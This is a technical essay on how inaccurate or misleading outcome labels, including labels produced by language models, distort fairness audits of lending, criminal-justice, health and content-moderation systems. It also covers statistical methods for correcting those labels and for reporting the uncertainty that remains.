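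Transcripts may also help explain why audits of speech recognition contradict one another. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, list some studies in which women fare worse than men, some in which they fare better, and some in which the result depends on the subgroup. They attribute much of this disagreement to differences in method, and recommend checking that the groups have equally good recordings and, in many cases, equally difficult texts. I would also check that the same transcribers, with the same instructions, worked on every group's recordings.

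### The same error rate in both groups

Wrong outcome labels can distort an audit even when they are equally common in both groups, if the groups' base rates differ. Suppose 50% of group A and 20% of group B repay, and the system approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. The clerk records the wrong outcome for a random 10% of each group.

| Measure | A: true | A: measured | B: true | B: measured | True gap | Measured gap |
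| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 74% | 80% | 61.5% | 0 | 12.5 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 26% | 20% | 21.6% | 0 | 4.4 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 74% | 50% | 50% | 30 | 24 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 32% | 32% | 18 | 18 |

Group B has 400 repayers and 1,600 defaulters. The clerk records 40 of the repayers as defaulters and 160 of the defaulters as repayers. Of the 520 people now recorded as repaying, 160 didn't, so q is 31%, compared with 10% in group A. Group B's measured true-positive rate therefore falls about three times as far as group A's, and the auditor reports a gap of 12.5 points even though the system has the same error rates in both groups.

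Wrong labels cause more distortion when the outcome is rarer. If 2% of a group have a disease, wrongly recording it in 1% of the healthy people makes a third of the recorded cases false.

Equal label error rates can also reverse a gap. Suppose the true-positive rate is 80% for group A and 70% for group B, but this time the base rate is 20% for A and 50% for B. With 10% of labels flipped in each group, the measured true-positive rates are 61.5% for A and 65% for B, so the disadvantaged group appears to have the higher rate.

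When u and v are the same in both groups, the gap in positive predictive value shrinks to 1 − u − v times its true size, here from 30 points to 24. Wrong labels can't create a gap where none exists, and they can't reverse its direction unless the average of u and v is more than one half. If an auditor has good reason to think that errors are equally common in both groups and unrelated to the predictions, a gap in predictive value is therefore safer evidence than a gap in true-positive rates. As the first example showed, this advantage disappears when one group has more errors than the other.

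Adebayo and colleagues applied equal errors to the test labels in real data. In six prediction tasks, most of them based on American census data, they flipped up to 30% of the labels at random and measured how much a fixed model's calibration error changed in each group. In the Adult data, flipping 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%. In every task, the smallest group's calibration error changed by a larger percentage than the largest group's.

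They attribute this to group size, because a few flipped labels can matter a great deal in a small group. But group size doesn't appear in any of the formulas above. A small group has more random error, which could explain part of the result. A systematic difference between the groups needs another cause, and the distribution of scores is a likely one. If a score s is perfectly calibrated and a share e of labels is flipped at random, the recorded outcome rate among people with that score is

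s + e(1 − 2s)

With 10% of labels flipped, a group whose members all score 0.1 ends up with a calibration error of 8 points, while a group whose members all score 0.4 ends up with one of only 2 points. Percentage changes also exaggerate the effect for any group that starts with a small calibration error. The experiment is good evidence that random label errors affect groups unequally, but it doesn't show that they always affect small groups more.

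### Errors that follow the prediction

Label errors often depend on the prediction, because the prediction changes what people do. Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people who will reoffend and 1,000 who won't. In both groups, a parole system flags 60% of those who will reoffend and 40% of those who won't. The police catch half of the reoffenders in group A. In group B, they watch flagged people more closely, so they catch 90% of the flagged reoffenders and half of the unflagged ones.

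| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged reoffenders caught | 300 of 600 | 540 of 600 |
| Other reoffenders caught | 200 of 400 | 200 of 400 |
| Measured true-positive rate (truly 60%) | 60% | 73% |
| Measured false-positive rate (truly 40%) | 46.7% | 36.5% |

The system looks more accurate for group B on both measures, although only the supervision differs. As with dropping incomplete records, the measured odds equal the true odds multiplied by a ratio. Here it is the ratio of the two catch rates, so the measured odds are 1.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 2.7.

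Label errors that are independent of the prediction make a system look worse than it is, but errors that depend on the prediction can make it look better. If the parole system flagged half of group B at random, it would have a measured true-positive rate of 64% and a false-positive rate of 42%. An auditor would conclude that the system had some ability to predict crime when it has none.

If the auditor doesn't know how the errors relate to the predictions, she can calculate the full range of possible rates. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, did this for COMPAS, where the label is rearrest but the outcome of interest is reoffending. They examined how the results would change if some white defendants had reoffended without being caught. For simplicity, they assumed that the police had caught every Black reoffender and arrested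 nobody wrongly.

Let α be the share of white defendants who reoffended unnoticed, and let FP and TN be the recorded false positives and true negatives as shares of all white defendants. The true false-positive rate then lies between

(FP − α) / (FP + TN − α) and FP / (FP + TN − α)

The lower limit applies if all the hidden reoffenders had high scores, and the upper limit if none did. (The lower limit is zero if α exceeds FP.) In ProPublica's original data, the recorded recidivism rate was 12 points lower for white defendants than for Black defendants. If hidden reoffending accounted for that whole difference, the ranges would be:

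| Measure | Black, recorded | White, recorded | White, possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False-positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 5% to 29% |
| False-negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | 37% to 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% | 59% to 94% |

Neither error rate for white defendants can reach the corresponding rate for Black defendants, so unequal policing on this scale couldn't account for all of ProPublica's finding. Fogliato and colleagues show that the true gap in false-positive rates is smaller than the recorded one only if fewer than about 23% of the hidden reoffenders had high scores. The true gap in false-negative rates is smaller only if more than about 52% did. These conditions can't both hold, and if the share with high scores is between those figures, both gaps are larger than ProPublica reported.

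Conclusions about calibration were much more fragile. COMPAS passed a standard test of calibration by race, but it would have failed if 20 white defendants, all with a score of 8 out of 10, had reoffended without being recorded as reoffenders. Whether that many did depends partly on the crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite limited evidence that unequal policing matters little for violent crime. But surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offenses.

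Label errors can correlate with a system's predictions even when nobody acts on those predictions. If the developer trained the system on labels from the same source as the audit data, the system has learned the labelers' mistakes, and the audit counts those mistakes as correct. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, showed this with 1,471 Twitter posts, each labeled as offensive or not by about ten people. They kept only each post's label from the person most biased against African American English, and used these labels for both training and testing. The model appeared more accurate for posts in African American English than for other posts, but it was less accurate for them when measured against more careful labels.

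As the researchers added training data, the measured gap shrank while the true gap grew. They deliberately chose the most biased labeler, so the experiment shows that the two gaps can move in opposite directions but doesn't establish how often this happens.

Heuser and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in speech recognition. Transcripts from the company Rev's system most closely matched those from Rev's human transcribers, who had followed the same style guide as the people who produced the system's training data. An auditor who bought reference transcripts from Rev would probably overestimate the accuracy of Rev's system.

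### Labels from language models

When the outcome is a judgment about a text, such as whether a post is hateful, many researchers use a language model to label examples because paying people to label thousands of them is slow and expensive. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most such evaluations either treat the model's labels as the truth or apply rough corrections, without estimating how often the labels are wrong.

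Label error rates can be high enough to distort an audit. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model's labels for hate speech matched the human labels in 86.4% of 7,838 cases. The paper argues that some noise is acceptable in exchange for a much larger test set. That may be right for measuring overall accuracy, but it is risky in a fairness audit. If the remaining 13.6% were random errors, equally common in both groups, and the base rates were again 50% and 20%, they would produce a false gap of 15 points in true-positive rates, which adding more texts wouldn't reduce.

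Studies of whether language models mislabel more often for some groups than for others have had fairly reassuring results. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found no consistent or substantial bias against the views of any demographic group. The models disagreed with people mostly on texts that people also disagreed about. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found no significant differences between groups in two of three datasets. In the third, the model disagreed with 38% of the labels from Black annotators and with 23% to 30% of those from other groups.

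Both studies grouped the annotators, whereas an auditor usually compares the people who wrote the texts or are described in them. A model could agree equally well with Black and white annotators and still mislabel more posts by Black authors.

The usual check on a labeling model can miss such a difference. *AccessEval* (2025), an audit of disability bias in language models, used another language model to score the answers from 1 to 10. It compared three candidate judges with human raters and found correlations of 0.78 to 0.86. But suppose a judge agreed perfectly with the human raters except that it took one point off every answer about disabled people. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the correlation would still be about 0.98, even though the judge would create a one-point gap. An auditor should therefore compare the judge with human raters separately for each group,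 and look at the average difference as well as the correlation.

Social science has better evidence on how often language-model labels lead to wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks with 18 language models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Many of these tests compared groups, for example by testing whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The conclusions differed from those based on human labels about 31% of the time with the best models and about half the time with small ones. Missed differences were more common than false ones.

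The study's analyses weren't fairness audits, and current models are stronger than the ones it used. Better models gave fewer wrong conclusions, but labeling performance accounted for only 8% of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion. Results close to the threshold of statistical significance were the most likely to be wrong, with error rates approaching 70%.

A dishonest auditor can also manipulate the result through the choice of model and instructions. By choosing among the models and a handful of rephrased prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and reverse the direction of 68% of the real differences. An auditor should commit to a model and prompt before she sees any gaps. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found in simulations that several kinds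 of judge bias caused many false alarms when the analysis did not correct the scores. Tests that used some human labels to correct them kept the false alarm rate near the intended 5%.

The most serious problem arises when the labeling model makes the same mistakes as the system under audit. Suppose a hate-speech filter wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 harmless posts by group A and 300 of 1,000 by group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the labeling model labels half of each group's wrongly flagged posts as hate speech, the measured false-positive rates are 50 / 950 and 150 / 850, and the measured gap shrinks to about 12 points. If it repeats every mistake, both measured rates are zero and the audit finds no gap.

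This is plausible when both systems are language models. *JABER* (2026), which presents a method for checking labels when human and AI annotators share a bias, cites research on correlated errors among language models, including Kohli's "Nine judges, two effective votes". Taking the majority label from several language models may therefore help less than it seems to.

### Accurate records of the wrong thing

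An outcome label can be accurate and still mislead if it records something other than what the decision is meant to be about. Li and colleagues call this a construct gap. They distinguish it from bias in human judgments and from measurement error, such as when a pulse oximeter misses low blood oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. Checking the file against the original documents can't reveal a construct gap, because the two will agree.

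The best-known example comes from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial system that hospitals used to choose patients for a program of extra care. The program was for people with complex health needs, but the system predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year. At a large academic hospital, the researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients with both costs and health:

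| | White patients | Black patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average cost at the median risk score | $4,995 | $5,147 |
| Average cost among the top 5% of scores | $34,059 | $35,541 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 3.8 | 4.8 |

An auditor who used cost as the outcome label would have found the system well calibrated by race, but one who used health would have found a large gap. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the program, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes at the same score. The two labels gave different results because the health system spent an average of about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients.

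A simplified example shows why cost labels hide a gap in how well a system finds ill patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 seriously ill white patients have high costs, but only 700 of 1,000 seriously ill Black patients do. A system that predicts high costs perfectly has a true-positive rate of 100% in both groups if the auditor uses cost as the label. If the auditor uses illness instead, the rate is 90% for white patients and 70% for Black patients. Making a system more accurate at predicting cost therefore makes it reproduce the difference in spending more closely.

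Selection rates wouldn't have exposed the bias either. Black patients made up 12% of the hospital's records but 17.7% of those the system automatically identified for the program. These figures imply selection rates of about 4.5% for Black patients and 2.8% for white patients, so an auditor looking only at selection rates might have concluded that the system favored Black patients. But Black patients were also sicker on average, and their selection rate wasn't high enough to reflect that.

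In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) use this case to argue that an audit should state who chose the system's objective and why the recorded outcome represents the underlying goal. They overstate the effect of changing the label when they write that a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients being swapped were equally sick. When they trained new models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group with cost as the label and 26.7% with the number of chronic conditions.

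*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional test of validity because it is reliable and easy to record. It would have passed a test on all patients together, since cost and illness are highly correlated overall. But comparing cost with illness separately for each race is also a test of validity, and it reveals the problem. An auditor can make the same comparison for any doubtful label if she can get a second measure of the outcome for at least some of the people in the file.

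The second measure may also be inaccurate, because it counts a chronic condition only if a doctor has diagnosed it. If poor access to care left more of the Black patients' illnesses undiagnosed, the real difference in health at a given score was larger than 26%. Cost would be the right label for an auditor checking whether an insurer's budget forecasts are equally accurate for both groups.

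## Finding and correcting wrong outcome labels

An auditor who can pay to relabel records can measure the errors in the original outcome labels and correct her estimate of the gap between groups. If she has no trusted labels, she can only look for suspicious records or calculate how many label errors would overturn her finding.

### Relabeling a random sample

In the running example, a clerk recorded 20% of group B's repayers as defaulters, which raised the group's measured false-positive rate from 20% to 30%. An auditor who suspects this can check the bank statements of a few hundred borrowers to see who repaid.

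She should draw a random sample from each combination of group, prediction and recorded label, which makes eight cells for two groups. A simple random sample of the whole file would consist mostly of group A. She needs both approved and refused borrowers because label errors can depend on the prediction. If she relabels 100 people in each of group B's four cells, a typical result would be:

| Cell in group B | People | Wrong labels among 100 | Estimated wrong labels in the cell |
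| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved, recorded as repaid | 640 | 0 | 0 |
| Approved, recorded as defaulted | 360 | 44 | 158 |
| Refused, recorded as repaid | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| Refused, recorded as defaulted | 840 | 5 | 42 |

Of the 1,200 recorded defaulters, about 200 repaid. That leaves 1,000 real defaulters, 202 of them approved, so the corrected false-positive rate is 20.2%. (Finding no errors among 100 recorded repayers doesn't prove that there are none. The Wilson interval for that cell runs up to 3.7%.)

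The people who relabel cases shouldn't know the borrower's group, the model's prediction or the original label, since any of these could sway their judgment in a doubtful case. If they can't avoid learning the group, for instance because they hear an accent in a recording, the auditor can at least give them all the same instructions and have two people label some of the same cases.

Adding more raters of the same kind can make a shared bias worse, so better evidence about each case is usually more useful than another rater. Suppose three raters each independently call 40% of group A's ambiguous posts offensive and 60% of group B's. The majority label is then "offensive" for 35% of A's posts and 65% of B's, so the gap grows from 20 points to 30. In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) prove that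 the gap in majority labels approaches the true gap as the crowd grows, but only if enough of the raters are reliable. They warn that in small crowds with a common bias, majority voting can accumulate the bias instead of filtering it out.

Gao and Gronsbell report that labeling one hospital discharge summary can take ten minutes, so relabeling 100 summaries in each of eight cells could take one reader more than 130 hours. An auditor can save time by starting with about 25 per cell and using the rest of the budget in the cells where relabeling reduces uncertainty most. For group B's false-positive rate, that is the cell of approved people recorded as defaulters, which accounts for over 90% of the variance due to relabeling.

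### Inverting the label-error equations

Sometimes the trusted labels come from somewhere else, such as an earlier check of the same clerk's work at another branch. The shares in the table above can't be applied to another branch if its repayment rate is different. In group B, 200 of the 1,200 recorded defaulters (17%) had really repaid. At a branch where 80% of borrowers repay, that share would be 44% with the same clerk. The rates at which he mislabels repayers (u, here 20%) and defaulters (v, here zero) stay the same.

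The auditor can therefore take u and v from the other branch and run the label-error equation for predictive values backwards. Among people with the same prediction, she can recover the share who really repaid:

true share = (recorded share − v) / (1 − u − v)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In group B, 64% of approved people are recorded as having repaid, so the true share is 0.64 / 0.8 = 80%, or 800 people. For refused people, the recorded share is 16%, so the true share is 0.16 / 0.8 = 20%, or 200 people. The group therefore has 1,000 repayers and 1,000 defaulters. The system approved 200 of the defaulters, so the false-positive rate is 20%. It approved 800 of the repayers, so the true-positive rate is 80%.

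The calculation can also reveal a bad estimate of u. If the estimate from the other branch had been 40%, the share of approved people who repaid would come out at 107%. With v at zero, u can't be higher than 36% among the approved.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested the Rogan–Gladen correction with trusted labels from an unrepresentative sample, using about 10,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. One answer was better in about 51% of comparisons. When that share was 30% or 70% in the trusted sample, a method that converts scores directly into probabilities was off by 14 percentage points in one direction or the other. The Rogan–Gladen estimate was off by no more than 0.7 points on average.

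### What uncertain error rates do to the interval

The auditor only has an estimate of u, and its uncertainty carries over to the corrected rate. Near the true value, an error of one point in u shifts group B's corrected false-positive rate by about 0.75 points in the opposite direction. With all 2,000 members of group B in the file, and assuming the clerk never records a defaulter as a repayer, the 95% intervals are:

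| What the auditor knows | False-positive rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, so she uses the recorded labels | 30% | 27.4% to 32.6% |
| u is exactly 20% | 20% | 16.7% to 23.3% |
| u is 20% among 400 verified repayers | 20% | 15.6% to 24.4% |
| u is 20% among 100 verified repayers | 20% | 13.2% to 26.8% |
| u is 20% among 25 verified repayers | 20% | 7.8% to 32.2% |

The narrowest interval does not contain the true rate. With only 25 verified repayers, the corrected interval is wide enough to include the uncorrected 30%. If the auditor can relabel people from the audit file itself, correcting each cell separately is more precise. With 100 people relabeled in each of the four cells, the interval extends only 3.5 points on either side.

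Poor labels make inversion much less precise, because the formula divides by 1 − u − v. If both error rates are 10%, this multiplies the sampling error of the recorded share by 1.25, and if both are 40%, by 5. If u and v add up to one, the recorded labels contain no information about the true outcomes, and the formula divides by zero.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) shows the limits of checking only a small sample of labels. It compared two conditions in a language model evaluation, using an automatic scorer and 48 relabeled answers per condition. The correction reduced the difference between the conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, but the interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7. The paper rightly concludes that such an estimate can't support a headline claim.

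Estimating a single pair of error rates for both groups to save money can make an audit worse when the groups' error rates differ. In the running example, the clerk misrecorded 200 of group B's 1,000 repayers and none of group A's 4,000, so the pooled u is 4%. Applying 4% to both groups gives a false-positive rate of 28.6% for B and 17.4% for A, which widens the false gap from 10 points to 11.2.

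Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure when comparing two language models, instead of two groups of people, using labels from a third model acting as a judge. On biology questions, one judge's value of 1 − u − v was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models could rank the wrong one higher, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's quality separately for each model and distrusting a shared correction if the estimates differ. Even if the estimates are similar, the sample may be too small to reveal a difference. A fairness audit therefore needs trusted labels from every group.

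The bootstrap is a convenient way to compute the interval. The auditor resamples the audit file and the trusted sample separately, re-estimates the error rates each time, and recalculates the gap.

### Correcting machine-made labels with a few trusted ones

When a language model can label every record cheaply, the auditor can use a few trusted labels to correct the model's average error. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for combining a small trusted dataset with many machine predictions. For a simple share, the estimate is

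corrected share = machine share in the full file − (machine share − trusted share) in the trusted sample

Suppose a hate-speech filter flagged 10,000 posts by group B, and the auditor wants its positive predictive value, the share of those posts that are really hateful. A language model labels 62% of them as hateful. People check a random 200 and label 61% as hateful, while the model labels 63% of the same 200 as hateful. The model's share is therefore 2 points too high, and subtracting 2 points from 62% gives a corrected share of 60%.

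If the model recognizes 90% of hateful posts and 80% of harmless ones, the standard error is 2.7 points. With the 200 trusted labels alone, it would be 3.5 points, so adding the machine labels reduces the error about as much as adding 130 trusted labels would. The auditor repeats this for group A, using trusted labels from that group, and subtracts one group's estimate from the other's to get the gap. Because each group has its own correction, the gap is not biased even if the model makes more mistakes about one group than the other.

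An auditor calculates a group's true-positive rate from two corrected shares. She estimates the share of all the group's posts that are both hateful and flagged, then divides it by the share that are hateful. Her trusted sample must therefore include posts that the filter let through.

Gao and Gronsbell's semi-supervised method is closely related. They used 872 trusted labels and 28,766 unlabeled patients to audit a model that detects depression from discharge summaries, and found no significant gap between white and non-white patients. In simulations, they also tested Ji and colleagues' calibration-curve method with a curve of the wrong shape. Its 95% intervals contained the true gap in about 70% of runs with 400 labels and in fewer than 40% of runs with 1,000.

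Prediction-powered inference avoids that problem as long as the trusted sample is random. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions make the method less efficient but don't invalidate it. But the predictions must be independent of the trusted labels. If an auditor adjusts her prompt until the model agrees with the 200 checked posts, and then uses the same 200 to measure its errors, she will get an interval that is too narrow.

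With a random trusted sample, this approach is also more precise than inversion. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that its variance in large samples is always lower unless the machine labels are perfect. They tested both methods on pairs of chatbots, with 414 to 494 comparisons of answers per pair and human labels for 10% of them. The 90% intervals from inversion were 76 to 96 percentage points wide on average, so they ruled out little of the possible range from 0% to 100%. An improved version of prediction-powered inference gave intervals of 27 to 30 points.

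### When machine labels gain little

The benefit depends on how closely the machine labels track the trusted ones within each group. If their correlation is ρ and the supply of machine labels is unlimited, n trusted labels become worth at most n / (1 − ρ²):

| Correlation | What 200 trusted labels are worth |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

*PPI++* (2023) points out that the original method can do worse than ignoring the machine labels. In the example, if a language model labeled only 60% of hateful posts and 60% of harmless ones correctly, the interval would be 28% wider than the one from the 200 trusted labels alone. *PPI++* gives the machine labels a weight, estimated from the data, that falls towards zero when they are uninformative. In large samples, this version is never worse than using trusted labels alone.

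In small samples, adding machine labels can make the estimate less precise, because the auditor has to estimate their weight from the same few trusted labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, machine labels help only if their correlation with the trusted labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of trusted labels. This threshold is 0.35 for 10 trusted labels and 0.14 for 50. They also found that using the same labels to set the weight and compute the estimate tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. Splitting the sample in two fixes this but raises the correlation needed. In an audit, n is the number of trusted labels in one group, so the smallest group is the most likely to gain nothing from machine labels.

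When the labeling model is no better than the system it evaluates, it can also replace only a limited share of the trusted labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this share is at most half, and in their experiments it was even smaller. This matters for audits of the newest language models, since a better model to do the labeling may not exist.

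### Flagging doubtful labels without trusted ones

An auditor with no trusted labels can look for records whose labels seem wrong given everything else in the file. The best-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues described in 2021. For the lender's file, it would work like this:

1. Split the records into five parts. Train a model on four of them to predict the recorded label, apply it to the fifth, and rotate until every record has a prediction from a model that never saw it. This is called cross-fitting.
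2. For each label, compute the average probability the model gives that label among the records that carry it. This average is the label's threshold. Suppose it is 75% for repayment.
3. Flag a record if the model prefers the other label and gives it a probability at or above that label's threshold. A recorded defaulter with a 90% predicted chance of repayment gets a flag, while one with a 65% chance doesn't.
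4. Compare the share of flagged records between groups, and check which way the suspected errors run.

The thresholds allow for a model that is generally more confident about one label than the other.

In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models that outline objects in pictures. The label is a mask, a human-drawn outline that marks which pixels belong to the object. In a set of 30,000 face images, they shrank the masks for some of the women and left the men's intact. They trained a model on these masks and measured how well its outlines overlapped with the same masks.

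With half of the women's masks corrupted, the measured gap between men and women was 11.4 points and the true gap, against the intact masks, was 5.5. With three quarters corrupted, the measured gap fell to 10.0 points while the true gap rose to 17.0. An auditor who saw only the measured gap would have thought the model was becoming fairer. The model was learning to draw women's outlines too small, and those outlines scored better as more of the masks used to measure the gap were corrupted.

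Confident learning detected the problem at moderate levels of corruption. Flagged pixels, as a share of the object's size, stayed around 3% for men, but for women they rose from 3.1% with intact masks to 9.3% with a quarter of the masks corrupted and 15.0% with half corrupted. The flags also correctly showed that the women's masks were too small. When all the women's masks were corrupted, however, this signal lost half its strength, because the model had learned the faulty outlines and its predictions no longer differed from them.

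The method also flags cases that are merely hard. In a set of skin-lesion images, it flagged 27.2% of those showing darker skin and 13.9% of those showing lighter skin before the researchers had changed any labels. The original annotators may have done worse on darker skin, but lower contrast could also have made those lesions harder for the model to outline. Because either problem could produce these flags, Parikh and colleagues treat them as signs of possible label bias and recommend checking them with experts or against a verified subset.

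Like a language model used for labeling, the checking model may make the same mistakes as the system under audit. If both wrongly predict that 200 of group B's repayers will default, confident learning could flag these correct labels as errors. Changing them to defaults would raise group B's measured true-positive rate from 80% to 100%.

Flags are therefore best used to decide which records to relabel. The auditor should also check a random sample of unflagged records and weight the two samples by the number of records each represents. If she checks only flagged records, she will miss any wrong label that matches the model's prediction, and she can't estimate u or v.

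### Asking how much error would overturn the finding

Some outcomes can't be relabeled. For example, an auditor can't look up who committed a crime but was never caught. She can still do a sensitivity analysis, in which she assumes a range of label error rates and finds the rate at which her conclusion changes.

For the lender, the 10-point gap in false-positive rates disappears if the clerk misrecorded 20% of group B's repayers. If he misrecorded 10%, a gap of 6 points remains. These figures assume that he made mistakes equally often for approved and refused people. If he made mistakes only for approved people, misrecording 16% of the repayers would be enough to remove the gap, so a careful analysis varies both the number of errors and how they are split between approved and refused people.

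Fogliato and colleagues did this for two risk assessment tools, where rearrest stands in for reoffending. They again assumed that the police never arrested some white reoffenders, and gave those reoffenders the risk scores that would change the result most. The approach stays the same if some Black reoffenders also escaped arrest, because it depends on how many more white reoffenders did.

Besides COMPAS, they examined a tool they had built from Pennsylvania sentencing records and tested on 55,031 offenders. They checked whether race still helped to predict rearrest once the score was known. It didn't for COMPAS, which therefore appeared calibrated, but the Pennsylvania tool overestimated white offenders' risk. The table shows how much hidden reoffending would overturn each finding. The last row applies their formula for error rates to ProPublica's original data.

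| Finding when rearrest is the label | Hidden reoffenders needed, as a share of all white people in the data |
| --- | --- |
| COMPAS is calibrated by race | 4% if their scores are unfavorable, about 7% whatever their scores |
| The Pennsylvania tool overestimates white offenders' risk | 3%, with suitable scores |
| COMPAS has a higher false-positive rate for Black defendants | 29%, all with low scores |

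A separate test compared rearrest rates at each score. Twenty hidden reoffenders with the same score were enough to break the calibration of COMPAS. When the researchers assumed that at most 10% of reoffenders at any score went unseen, it took 30. In Pennsylvania, the tool could be calibrated if 1,001 reoffenders, or only 6.9% of white reoffenders, escaped arrest. If more than about 13% of all white offenders were hidden reoffenders, the tool could even underestimate white offenders' risk.

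One objection is that a company could dismiss any unwelcome audit by assuming enough wrong labels, since some assumption can undo almost any result. The bounds can be very wide. One measure of a score's accuracy is the chance that a random reoffender has a higher score than a random non-reoffender, where 50% is no better than guessing. For white defendants, COMPAS achieved about 69%. If 12% of them were hidden reoffenders, the true figure could be anywhere from 51% to 84%.

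But some of these assumptions are more believable than others, and outside evidence can rule some out. To erase the false-positive gap in COMPAS, 68% of white defendants would have to be reoffenders, compared with a recorded 51% of Black defendants. The police would have to miss over 40% of the white reoffenders but none who had a high score, which is hard to believe. For the Pennsylvania finding, they would only have to miss about 7% more of the white reoffenders than of the Black ones. Surveys of drug use and arrests point to far larger differences for drug crimes, so the tool's apparent bias against white offenders could easily come from the arrest data.

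The evidence of equal policing for violent crime, though limited, would justify a narrower range of assumptions in an audit that counted only violent rearrests. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that studies of self-reported offending, wrongful arrests and wrongful convictions could narrow the range further. An auditor should use such sources to set a plausible range before calculating what would overturn her finding, so that she can't choose the range to protect it.

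## What the audit can report

After making her corrections, the auditor is usually left with two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from chance, which a confidence interval covers. The other comes from error rates she has to assume. She needs a single statement that covers both.

In the running example, the false-positive rate is 30% in group B and 20% in group A, a measured gap of 10 percentage points. Suppose the auditor can't check any bank statements. She assumes, from what she knows about the clerk, that he recorded between 0% and 20% of group B's repayers as defaulters, regardless of the system's prediction, and made no mistakes in group A.

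### Joining random and systematic error

She corrects the gap at several error rates within that range and computes a standard error for each:

| Share of B's repayers recorded as defaulters | Corrected gap | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| 10% | 6 points | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0 points | 1.8 |

Ignoring sampling error, the gap lies between 0 and 10 points. Extending each end by 1.96 standard errors widens that range to between −3.6 and +12.9 points.

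That is slightly wider than it has to be. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, distinguish an interval that covers the whole range from one that covers only the true value. The true gap can't be close to both ends of a wide range, so chance can push it outside the interval on only one side. For 95% confidence, 1.645 standard errors at each end are then enough:

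lower limit = smallest corrected gap − 1.645 × its standard error = −3.0

upper limit = largest corrected gap + 1.645 × its standard error = +12.4

The narrower the range of corrected gaps, the closer the multiplier must be to 1.96, the usual value for a single estimate.

This method is for error rates that the auditor has assumed. If she has measured the clerk's error rate by relabeling a sample, she should include the uncertainty of that measurement in the standard error. She shouldn't average over an assumed range. Treating every rate from 0 to 20% as equally likely would give a gap of about 6 points, but she has no evidence that they are equally likely. The 95% confidence level holds only if the clerk's real error rate is within her range.

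### Three verdicts

Before looking at the data, the auditor should set a tolerance, the largest gap she would accept. Suppose she chooses 5 points in either direction. She can then compare the combined interval with zero and with the tolerance:

| Verdict | Test | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report a gap | The whole interval lies on one side of zero | +7 to +13, if the lender's labels were all correct |
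| Report a range | The interval includes zero but excludes gaps beyond the tolerance in at least one direction | −3 to +12, with the clerk's possible errors |
| Report that the data cannot decide | The interval includes gaps beyond the tolerance in both directions | −16 to +16, as for the lender that didn't know whether refused applicants would have repaid |

The lender's audit gets the second verdict. Group B's false-positive rate could be 12 points higher than group A's, but it is unlikely to be more than 3 points lower. If an interval lies entirely within the tolerance, the auditor can report parity within that tolerance.

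A gap can differ from zero and still be acceptable. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) provides a test for whether a gap exceeds the tolerance, the largest gap considered acceptable. The auditor names the harmful direction in advance and computes a one-sided lower confidence bound for the gap. A bound above the tolerance establishes a violation. If the bound lies between zero and the tolerance, there is a gap, but it may be small enough to accept. A bound of zero doesn't establish any gap in that direction.

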